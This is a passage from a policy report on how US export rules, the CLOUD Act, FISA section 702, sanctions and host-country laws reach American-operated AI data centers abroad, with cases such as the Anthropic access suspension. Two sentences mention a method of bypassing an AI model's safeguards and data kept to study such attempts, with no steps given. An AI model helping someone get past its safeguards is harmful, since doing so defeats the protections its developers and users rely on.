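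BIS has also not made clear whether operators should count each tenant separately. Its explanation sometimes refers to computing power for "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries and sometimes to power for "an entity". If the threshold applies to each customer, an operator can rent 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a license. If it applies to their combined total, the operator needs a license for those 1,000 chips. A cautious operator would add the customers together until BIS clarifies this. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for public comments.

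### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a lot to Chinese companies with customers abroad. ByteDance needs computing power near TikTok's users to select their videos, and Chinese shopping apps need it to rank products.

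A GPU that selects videos can later be used to help train a language model. An American operator can see how many chips a tenant is using and how much power they draw, but it usually does not inspect the tenant's programs, and customers pay for that privacy. The operator could ask for a written declaration, put the exempt work on separate machines or limit the network connections between those machines. Limiting the connections would probably do more to prevent large training runs than a declaration would, because those runs need fast links among thousands of chips.

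Companies have begun to build recommender systems on the same kind of model that writes text. A shopping assistant that answers questions before suggesting a product falls somewhere between a recommender and a text generator, and BIS will have to decide how much of such a system still counts as a recommender. Its decision also matters for the February deadline, because a tenant whose work is exempt can stay without a license.

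### What an operator must learn about its tenants

BIS expects data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether persons in Group D:5 or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them, much like banks' know-your-customer checks. If a tenant wants more than a few hundred chips, the operator needs to know at least the tenant's legal name, its real headquarters, each company above it in the chain of ownership, and who will benefit from the computing. The operator also needs to know how much capacity the tenant and its affiliates already have at linked sites.

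The legal test is where a customer is headquartered, though its ownership can be evidence. A minority Chinese investor does not by itself bar a customer from renting, but the operator should ask who appoints the customer's directors and whether the computing is really for the investor. Because the EAR defines knowledge broadly, an operator that notices such signs and stops asking risks liability.

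An operator can easily find out that ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, even though its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A young company that has moved is harder to assess. Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A genuine move can take a company outside the headquarters test, so an operator has to judge whether the managers have moved too or only the registered address.

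Intermediaries cause the most serious problems. In the 2025 Malaysian case, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese company first signed its rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore increased its scrutiny, the Malaysian operator asked the Chinese company to sign through a Malaysian company instead. The Chinese company registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. An operator that checked only the directors and the place of registration would have found a local business.

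A reseller can hide a tenant more completely. It rents capacity in its own name and divides it among customers whom the data center never meets. The data center can require the reseller to identify them, but it then depends on the reseller's honesty, and some of those customers may be resellers too. Tenants also change after they pass the checks. A Chinese group can buy a customer, as with the German drug company in Abu Dhabi, or a customer can add capacity in small orders until it crosses the threshold. An operator that checks only when it opens an account will miss both kinds of change.

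American operators are better equipped than most to identify their customers because they run billing and identity systems across many countries, and can notice when two customers share a payment card, an administrator or a pattern of use. They may be less able to verify ownership where company registers are closed to the public. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended. Section 744.24 gives operators a strong reason to know their customers but does not set out a standard procedure for doing so.

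### The arguments over effectiveness and cost

Supporters see the rule as closing a gap in the chip controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar wrote that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years and that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to it. BIS makes the narrower argument that a company that needs a license to receive the chips should not be able to use them freely over a network. This is persuasive as a matter of consistency, because restricting purchases but not rentals makes little sense if the purpose is to limit what Chinese companies can compute.

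The rule is less consistent with the rest of US policy. Washington still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). An H200 that an American company operates in Johor is under closer American control than one in a Chinese company's own building, because the operator can see the tenant's usage and close the account. Licensing rentals strictly and sales generously would move chips from American-operated data centers to Chinese-operated ones. BIS could avoid this by licensing some rentals with conditions, which case-by-case review permits.

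The rule costs American cloud companies money, but the amount is easy to overstate. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a tenant with 760 H100s pays about $13 million a year, so paying lawyers for a few weeks to check who owns it should not make the contract unprofitable. Losing the customer would cost far more. But Malaysian and Indonesian competitors with Nvidia chips have to follow the same rule, so the tenant can't lawfully avoid it by switching to one of them. And while AI chips are scarce, an American company can probably rent the capacity to someone else.

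The rule could still put American companies at a disadvantage if BIS enforces it unevenly, because a company that follows the rule may lose its Chinese tenants to one that does not. American investigators can demand Oracle's customer records in the United States, but they may learn about a small operator in Jakarta only from a rival or a journalist, and BIS has few officers abroad to investigate. Bureaucracy Times notes that the government has not explained how it will measure success, or how much of the problem it could have solved by enforcing the earlier rules better.

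BIS's staff apparently did not write the rule, which may add to the uncertainty because they will have to answer operators' questions about linked data centers and recommender systems. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, referring to the role of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The bills in Congress

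Section 744.24 applies only when there is a transaction in chips, which leaves a gap for chips in the United States. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Virginia, nobody exports anything, and a change of use there is not an in-country transfer, because that term applies only to foreign countries. The rule therefore appears to restrict American operators more when they rent chips to Chinese customers in Johor than when they do so in the United States.

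The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the Commerce Department control remote access as well as exports, re-exports and transfers. The department could then require a license to rent out chips regardless of where they are or when they arrived, and would no longer need its current indirect threat to operators with existing tenants. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. A statute would also last longer than the November rule, which a later administration could withdraw.

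Congress has recently given more attention to three other bills. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July a plan to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. They are the AI Overwatch Act; the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where exported chips are; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The plan does not include the Remote Access Security Act.

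By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The chip measures still needed the support of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who first signaled it on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders could release the combined bill within days.

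Opponents of new chip controls want Congress to keep them out of the NDAA. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that Congress can protect American technology without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Chipmakers have the most to lose from the AI Overwatch Act, which according to Faisal would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Demand for American cloud services might rise, since Chinese companies that can't buy the chips would have more reason to rent them abroad. BIS would then have to decide, one license at a time, how much of that business to allow.

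## US orders to the owner: data demands and sanctions

Export rules apply when someone ships, sells or reassigns a chip. The US government can also give orders to the company that owns or runs a data center, even if no chip moves. It can require the company to hand over data stored abroad or forbid it to serve a particular customer. It can also apply pressure without issuing an order. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers in other countries, without explaining what law would allow it, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech companies' overseas data* (2026).

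### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug investigation for the contents of a Microsoft email account. Microsoft gave prosecutors the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Its American staff could have retrieved them from the United States. Prosecutors argued that the search would therefore take place in the United States, where Microsoft would open the files, while Microsoft argued that it would take place in Ireland.

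A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016, finding no sign that Congress had meant the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the law behind the warrant, to apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case on February 27, 2018. The lawyer Etienne Wery warned that week that a government victory could upend the whole cloud industry by letting the United States seize data from all of an American company's servers, including those of its foreign subsidiaries (Wery (2018), *L'avenir du cloud se joue … devant la cour suprême américaine*).

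The justices never decided the question because the CLOUD Act became law on March 23, 2018, and gave prosecutors the authority they had sought. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and in April the court dismissed the old case as moot.

Before the CLOUD Act, a prosecutor who wanted data from abroad could ask the other government for it under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which often took months. Investigators using this process must also know which country the data is in when they make the request, according to the US Department of Justice. That can be hard to determine because a cloud company may move files between countries automatically and split one customer's data among several.

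### A data demand, step by step

Suppose American prosecutors suspect that the German drug company from the earlier example committed fraud, and the files they want are on an American-operated server near Abu Dhabi.

The kind of order the prosecutors need depends on the data they want. To get the contents of the files, they need a search warrant from a judge, which requires probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a particular crime. A court order with a lower standard of proof is enough for records such as the company's login times. A subpoena, which usually needs no judge, covers the customer's name, address and payment details. The CLOUD Act did not change these standards, but it made the orders apply wherever the data is stored.

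The prosecutors then serve the order on the operator, which must be under US jurisdiction. Any company incorporated in the United States is under US jurisdiction. A foreign cloud company with enough American business may be too, so a customer does not necessarily escape the act by choosing a French provider with an office in New York.

The operator must produce whatever is within its "possession, custody, or control". The act does not define the phrase, which comes from the rules on exchanging documents in lawsuits. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data on demand, and others ask whether it has the practical ability to get it. An American parent usually has both for data held by a wholly owned subsidiary. Microsoft, a minority shareholder in G42, would probably have neither for data held by G42. A landlord that rents out locked rooms full of other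 companies' servers has no access to the files on them. European companies have designed some cloud services to keep data out of any American company's possession, custody, or control.

The CLOUD Act creates no new duty to decrypt, so the prosecutors could not read files that only the drug company has the keys to.

With a warrant, the prosecutors do not have to tell the customer about the search. The operator may tell the customer unless a judge forbids it, which the judge can do if a warning would probably lead the customer to destroy evidence, flee or intimidate witnesses. A 2017 Justice Department policy generally limits these gag orders to a year, so the drug company might learn of the search long after it happened. The department also advises prosecutors to approach a business customer directly when they can, and to go to its cloud provider only if approaching the customer would compromise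 the investigation, as it easily could when the customer itself is being investigated for fraud.

An operator that objects can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The CLOUD Act created a special motion for conflicts with foreign law, which the operator must normally file within 14 days. To use it, the operator must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the operator faces abroad, the importance of the evidence and whether prosecutors could get it another way.

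A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. By mid-2025 two were in force, with the United Kingdom since 2022 and Australia since 2024. Neither Germany nor the UAE had one, so the operator of the Abu Dhabi server could not have used the special motion. It could still ask the judge to defer to foreign law under the older doctrine of comity, or respect between courts, which the act preserved. Its chances would be modest, because the Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about a French law against disclosure, that such a law does not take away an American court's power to order production.

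The agreements also let foreign police send orders directly to American companies. US law would otherwise bar those companies from disclosing the contents of communications to a foreign government. The Department of Justice reported to Congress that from October 2022 to October 2024, Britain sent about 20,100 requests to American providers under its agreement, while the United States sent 63 to British ones. The gap reflects how much of the world's data American companies hold, since American prosecutors rarely need an agreement to obtain that data and foreign police often do.

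### Conflict with Article 48

If the same files were in Frankfurt and included patients' names, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would clearly apply. Under Article 48, a foreign court's or agency's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A CLOUD Act warrant served directly on an American company bypasses those treaties.

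The article still allows data to be sent abroad on the regulation's other grounds. According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities completed in June 2025, a company needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a permitted ground for the transfer. An American warrant alone provides neither. Some exceptions might permit the transfer, such as the one for an important public interest that EU law recognizes, but the authorities interpret them narrowly.

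A company that discloses the data anyway risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, the maximum would be about $11.3 billion. A company that refuses the American order risks being held in contempt of court, with fines that can grow each day until it complies.

No European authority appears to have fined a cloud company for obeying an American criminal warrant. The nearest case is the €1.2 billion fine the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in May 2023 for routinely sending Europeans' data to the United States, where the government could obtain it under surveillance law. That fine did not depend on any single order.

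An operator caught between the two laws has several ways to delay or avoid the conflict. It can persuade the prosecutors to get the data from the customer instead, negotiate a narrower demand, suggest that they use the treaty with Germany, or challenge the order in court. If these fail, it has to break one of the laws, or obey the warrant and argue in Europe that an exception applied. Its best protection is to let customers hold encryption keys that it cannot use, but it has to arrange this before the demand arrives.

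Article 48 protects only personal data, and most of the valuable material in an AI data center is not personal. A drug company's molecular models or the weights of a translation system usually contain no information about identifiable people, although a model can memorize some from its training data. Since September 2025, a separate law, the Data Act, has required cloud providers to take reasonable measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law.

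### What an order can reach in an AI data center

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act for email and early computer bureaus, but its definition of a "remote computing service" also fits chip rentals. The definition covers storage or processing that a company offers to the public over a network, which includes a hyperscaler's GPU rentals.

| Material | Who could produce it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
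| Prompts and answers | The company running the AI service | It must have kept them |
| Training data | The operator of the storage | The customer may hold the encryption keys |
| A customer's model weights | The operator of the storage | A warrant must connect them to a crime |
| Login times, usage and payments | The operator | Few; prosecutors can get these more easily |
| Data in a chip's memory | Usually nobody, once the job ends | No copy remains |

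Prompts are probably the most useful data to an ordinary criminal investigator, because people type plans and confessions into chatbots. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Undercover agents already knew some of the prompts and wanted OpenAI to identify the user. The warrant would have been just as valid if OpenAI had stored the records in Frankfurt.

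How long a company keeps prompts therefore matters at least as much as where it keeps them. The AI company Anthropic requires customer data from its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If a court order were served during those 30 days, the company would have data to hand over. Prosecutors can ask a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they obtain the order, and can renew that request once.

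A warrant for model weights would be much less routine, but prosecutors could plausibly seek one in a trade secrets case if they suspected that a customer had trained its model on stolen material. A copy of the weights would give the government a working model as well as evidence.

None of these orders gives the government a general right to use the data center. A warrant covers specified evidence that already exists. It does not let an agency run its own programs on the GPUs, make the operator train a model, or take the machines away from a tenant. Intercepting communications as they happen requires a separate wiretap order, which has stricter conditions. A US intelligence agency that wanted computing power in Frankfurt would ordinarily have to rent it like any other customer.

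### Surveillance under FISA section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has given intelligence agencies a broader power than prosecutors have. It let them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each target. The agencies had to be seeking foreign intelligence, but they did not have to suspect the target of a crime or of working for a foreign government. They had about 292,000 targets in 2024.

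The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted a yearly certification with rules for choosing surveillance targets and handling the results. If the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the rules, the government could send directives requiring companies to help. The companies covered include remote computing services, so an American firm that rents out GPUs or runs a chatbot can probably receive a directive.

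In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The New York Times reported that the change followed a court victory by a data center company that had argued it was not covered. The wider definition matters for leased buildings because a landlord with no access to the files on its tenants' servers has little to produce under the CLOUD Act, but does have access to the equipment.

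The reach of a Section 702 directive to servers abroad is less settled than that of a CLOUD Act warrant. Section 702 limits where the target may be but does not mention where the data is stored. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes it as authority for "domestic" surveillance of people abroad. The government would probably argue, much as it did in the Microsoft case, that an American company retrieving a file from Dublin is acting in the United States.

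Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal, but the surveillance continues. Orders and directives issued before the repeal remain valid until they expire, and the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March. Agencies can therefore keep collecting data until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

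Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating after June, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that people on all sides expected challenges from companies to fail. In a close precedent, Yahoo resisted a directive when the surveillance law it was issued under expired in 2008, and the court held that the directive still applied. The government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day.

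Unless Congress acts, after March the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An engineer at a German drug company could have been a target under section 702 if the engineer's messages had intelligence value, but that would not be enough under the stricter rule. The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew section 702 before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and privacy advocates have long sought a warrant requirement. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

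### The French Senate hearing and the companies' figures

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France. The questions concerned data that Microsoft handles through UGAP, which buys for French schools, town halls and other public offices, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. The senators asked whether Carniaux could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without explicit French permission, PPC Land reports.

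Carniaux answered that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He and a colleague described Microsoft's efforts to protect the data, but accepted that the company had to obey a valid American order. They said, in ActuIA's translation, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

The answer was accurate, since Microsoft France cannot promise that its American parent will disobey American law. It surprised people mainly because companies often present local storage as protection. Buying through a French reseller does not solve the problem either. Microsoft told a 2026 parliamentary inquiry that it does not bid directly for French public contracts but leaves this to resellers and other partners, according to the Assemblée nationale. A town hall may therefore have a contract only with a French company, while Microsoft still has the control over the data that an American court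 would look for.

Such disclosures appear to be rare, based on the companies' own figures. Microsoft's half-yearly reports have typically shown around a hundred US warrants for consumers' content stored outside the United States, and very few disclosures of foreign business customers' content. Amazon reports that, since it began publishing the number in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored abroad.

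These figures cover criminal and other law enforcement demands. For national security orders, companies are allowed to publish only broad ranges, after a delay, and the ranges do not show how many of the customers used foreign data centers. A low count in past years is also weak evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute between Washington and a European government. Carniaux's answer is more useful here because it describes what the company would have to do.

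In a summary published by the Sénat, the French inquiry also blamed the French state for failing to meet the challenge of protecting public data from the technology giants. The US government has defended the CLOUD Act against such criticism, and in a memo of November 23, 2026, the State Department told diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the law by December 19 (EconoTimes, *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections*, 2026). In the same memo, it warned that French cloud certification and a draft EU law could shut American companies out of some government contracts (Kasanmascheff, *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access to Public Contracts Abroad*, 2026).

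### How sanctions stop a service

Sanctions require a company to stop dealing with someone. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block the property of particular people or organizations. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes their names. It is then illegal for Americans to provide them with money, goods or services, including cloud computing. The ban automatically extends to any company at least half owned by people or organizations on the list.

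"Americans" here includes companies organized under US law and their foreign branches. Except under the Cuba and Iran programs, sanctions generally do not bind a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary. But American managers and engineers at the parent may not help the subsidiary serve a listed customer. A hyperscaler usually runs its billing, accounts and software updates centrally, so its Irish subsidiary would find it hard to keep serving that customer without the parent's help.

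OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if the company did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum is about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and willful violations can bring prison sentences. Since the penalty for keeping one small account open can be thousands of times what the account earns, companies tend to cut off service quickly and sometimes more widely than the law requires. OFAC can grant a license to continue service.

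If a tenant in Johor is under US sanctions, an American operator has to close the tenant's account and freeze any prepaid balance. The US government doesn't get the tenant's data or any computing power as a result. The sanctions rules developed around bank deposits and cargo, and they give less guidance on what the operator should do with the tenant's stored files.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigations of Israel. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

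Microsoft disputed part of this version of events. Its president, Brad Smith, told reporters in June that the company had not stopped providing services to the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The statement does not show whether Microsoft closed the official's account or the court did, perhaps after Microsoft had made clear that the account could not stay open.

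The two accounts agree that Khan, an official of an international court in the Netherlands, lost an American service after an American president sanctioned him. The sanctions covered Khan and not the whole court, so Microsoft could keep serving everyone else there. If they had covered the court itself, Microsoft would have needed a license to do so. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

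A few weeks before the Associated Press report, Smith had promised that Microsoft would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise would matter in a general shutdown, but it is of little use to one sanctioned person, who can lose service while Microsoft's European operations continue.

### Nayara Energy

On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft holds a 49.13% stake. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams services. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara.

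Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the European rules and had cut off Nayara's access to its own data, even though Nayara had fully paid for its licenses. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, about a week after suspending them, according to Reuters. It had earlier told Reuters that it was in talks with the EU about keeping the service running.

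EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, so they apply directly to Microsoft's European subsidiaries and staff. They generally do not apply to an American company serving an Indian one in India. Microsoft may have found it hard to keep its European operations out of the service, or it may have been cautious. Either way, an Indian company lost its email because of an EU decision and got it back after going to court in Delhi, where Microsoft has property and customers to lose.

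The United States sanctioned Rosneft in October 2025. The sanctions did not automatically extend to Nayara because Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it, just below the 50 percent threshold. If Rosneft had owned 50 percent, Microsoft would have needed a license from OFAC to continue serving Nayara.

### The Israeli military unit

In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's data centers in Europe, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened an investigation. On September 25, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

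No government had ordered this. Microsoft relied on its terms of service, which prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith wrote that Microsoft had worked from its own business records, such as invoices and internal messages, and had not read the customer's content.

The decision had a limited effect on the recordings. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and was planning to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the ministry, including cybersecurity work. The unit had much more time to prepare than Khan and Nayara did. A customer with enough warning can move its data elsewhere, though finding equivalent AI services may take longer.

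### The order to Anthropic

The broadest recent cutoff happened without sanctions. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

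The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly, or for AI models that had previously been free of export controls.

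Amazon's cloud service, which offers Anthropic's models to its customers, reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). The government did not need to order each data center, or even Amazon, to act. The chips abroad kept running and Anthropic's older models stayed available, but a customer in Frankfurt who depended on Fable lost access to it overnight.

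The department relaxed the ban in stages. It first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable on June 30. In return for smoother relations, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

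European politicians saw the episode as proof of an American "kill switch". In a July 16 cable, quoted in Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech 'kill switch'* (2026), the State Department told its diplomats to reply that the government had no "magic button" and that pausing narrow uses of a technology was different. The cable is right about the mechanism, since the government sent a letter and the company acted on it. But the distinction makes little practical difference to a foreign customer if the company obeys the same evening.

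Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that the safety concerns behind the order were understandable. But Fishman thought the administration would struggle to persuade Europeans that it would never use their dependence on American AI against them, because it had used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals.

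## What the host country can require

Before an American company installs any chips in a data center abroad, the host country can block the purchase of the site, refuse planning permission or withhold a grid connection. Once the data center is running, the host can set security rules, demand data, restrict the AI services the company sells and tax the data center's electricity. Most of these powers let a government delay or stop a data center, but very few let it decide what the chips compute.

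### Screening the investor

Many governments review foreign investments in sensitive businesses and can block them. In May 2026, the Netherlands blocked the American IT company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, for €100 million. Solvinity runs the platform that hosts DigiD, the digital identity Dutch residents use to log in to government services. The Dutch screening bureau, created in 2020, had never blocked an American acquisition before, van den Berg and Sterling reported for Reuters.

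The bureau worried that US authorities could use American law to get sensitive information from Solvinity through Kyndryl, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition*. Houthoff's *Kyndryl/Solvinity* (2026) also lists the foreign reach of US legislation among the reasons for the ban. An American company can therefore lose a deal because of laws such as the CLOUD Act, even if no prosecutor serves an order.

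The Dutch government relied on the Telecommunications Act, which lets it weigh the public interest as well as national security. Prompers and Coleman, lawyers at Linklaters, report that officials discussed conditions that might have saved the Solvinity deal but found them insufficient. The lawyers add that a British private equity firm had owned most of the company since 2014, before the Netherlands had these screening rules.

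Solvinity and its majority shareholder asked a Rotterdam court to suspend the ban. The court refused in July because the case was not urgent. However, it criticized the responsible minister for withholding too much information and ordered her to pay the other parties' costs. The minister upheld the ban in October after a second review, according to the Dutch government's *Afloop beroepstermijn investeringstoets Solvinity* (2026). On December 3 she told parliament that the company behind Solvinity had appealed (Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026)).

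The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) requires every EU country to have a system for screening foreign investment and sets a minimum list of sensitive sectors. It also covers purchases made through an EU subsidiary that a foreign company controls, so Microsoft could not avoid a review by buying through its Irish company. The regulation applies from January 17, 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

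The Solvinity case was a takeover, but most American data centers abroad are new buildings. EU countries may also screen new construction, though the EU's foreign investment screening regulation does not oblige them to require advance approval, as A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* explains.

### Planning permission and grid connections

For a company that builds on empty land, planning permission is usually a bigger obstacle than foreign-investment screening. In August 2024, South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data center at Grange Castle because the electricity network lacked capacity and the plans included too little on-site renewable power. The council used ordinary Irish planning law and did not have to raise security or Google's nationality.

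Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had accepted very few new ones around Dublin for several years. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator set terms for new connections. A new data center must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its demand, and must make that power available to the wholesale market. After a transition period, it must also cover 80% of its yearly consumption with new renewable projects in Ireland.

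Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 to save land and electricity. It resumed in 2022 with a competition, and in July 2023 it chose four winners to share about 80 megawatts: Microsoft, the American company Equinix, the data center operator GDS, and a partnership between the Australian company AirTrunk and ByteDance. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 80 megawatts would power about 40,000 AI chips.

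Singapore judged the proposals partly on energy efficiency and partly on what they would do for its economy. A competition like this gives the host country more influence than an ordinary permit, because applicants may offer things the law doesn't require.

Some governments are trying to approve data centers faster. According to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. The act aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years, partly through quicker permits. It would also set sovereignty rules for public bodies that buy cloud services.

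The planning authority has less power once the data center opens. It can still enforce the permit's conditions, such as limits on noise or diesel generator use, but it can't easily revoke the permit if the owner has met those conditions.

### Security rules for a running data center

Governments increasingly classify data centers as critical infrastructure, like power stations and ports. In the EU, the main law is the NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity. A large operator must register with a national authority, manage its security risks and report serious incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The authority can inspect the site, order changes and fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If these measures fail, it can seek to have the chief executive temporarily barred from managing the company.

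NIS 2 generally assigns security supervision of cloud and data center companies to the country where the company has its main EU establishment. If an American company manages its European security from Dublin, Irish rather than German officials supervise its data center in Frankfurt.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed to forbid operators from using, in key equipment, components from suppliers it considers high-risk. A breach could bring a fine of up to 7% of worldwide revenue, according to A&O Shearman. Such a rule could eventually determine which hardware an owner may install, although Chinese suppliers are a more likely target than Nvidia.

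A host country can put pressure on a data center operator through its tenants, as a 2023 outage in Singapore shows. On October 14, the cooling failed at an Equinix data center during an upgrade, disrupting services at the banks DBS and Citibank and causing about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals to fail. Singapore's financial regulator had no direct authority over Equinix, but it supervised DBS, which had already had several outages that year. The regulator barred DBS from making nonessential IT changes for six months. A bank that has been through this will probably demand better backup systems from its data center operator.

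Singapore has since classed data centers as "foundational digital infrastructure" and published guidance on risk assessments and disaster recovery. Saudi Arabia divides responsibility between a communications regulator, which oversees cloud computing and data centers, and a national cybersecurity authority, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Amazon expects to open its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026), so it will have to deal with both agencies.

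### Orders for data

A host country's police can usually get a court order for data, just as American prosecutors can. Since August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has made such orders easier to send across borders within the EU. Authorities in one member state can order a cloud company's representative in another to produce data, wherever the company stores it, normally within 10 days and in emergencies within eight hours.

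Where no CLOUD Act agreement applies, a German court could order an American company to produce emails from a server in Frankfurt even though American law requires the company to withhold them. This is the reverse of the conflict that arises when American authorities demand data protected by EU law.

A host can also threaten to suspend a whole service. In August 2010, the United Arab Emirates said it would suspend BlackBerry's email and messaging in October because its Canadian maker handled the encrypted data abroad, out of reach of Emirati law. Three days before the deadline, the regulator said the service now complied and would continue. Neither side explained publicly what had changed.

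### The UK's order to Apple

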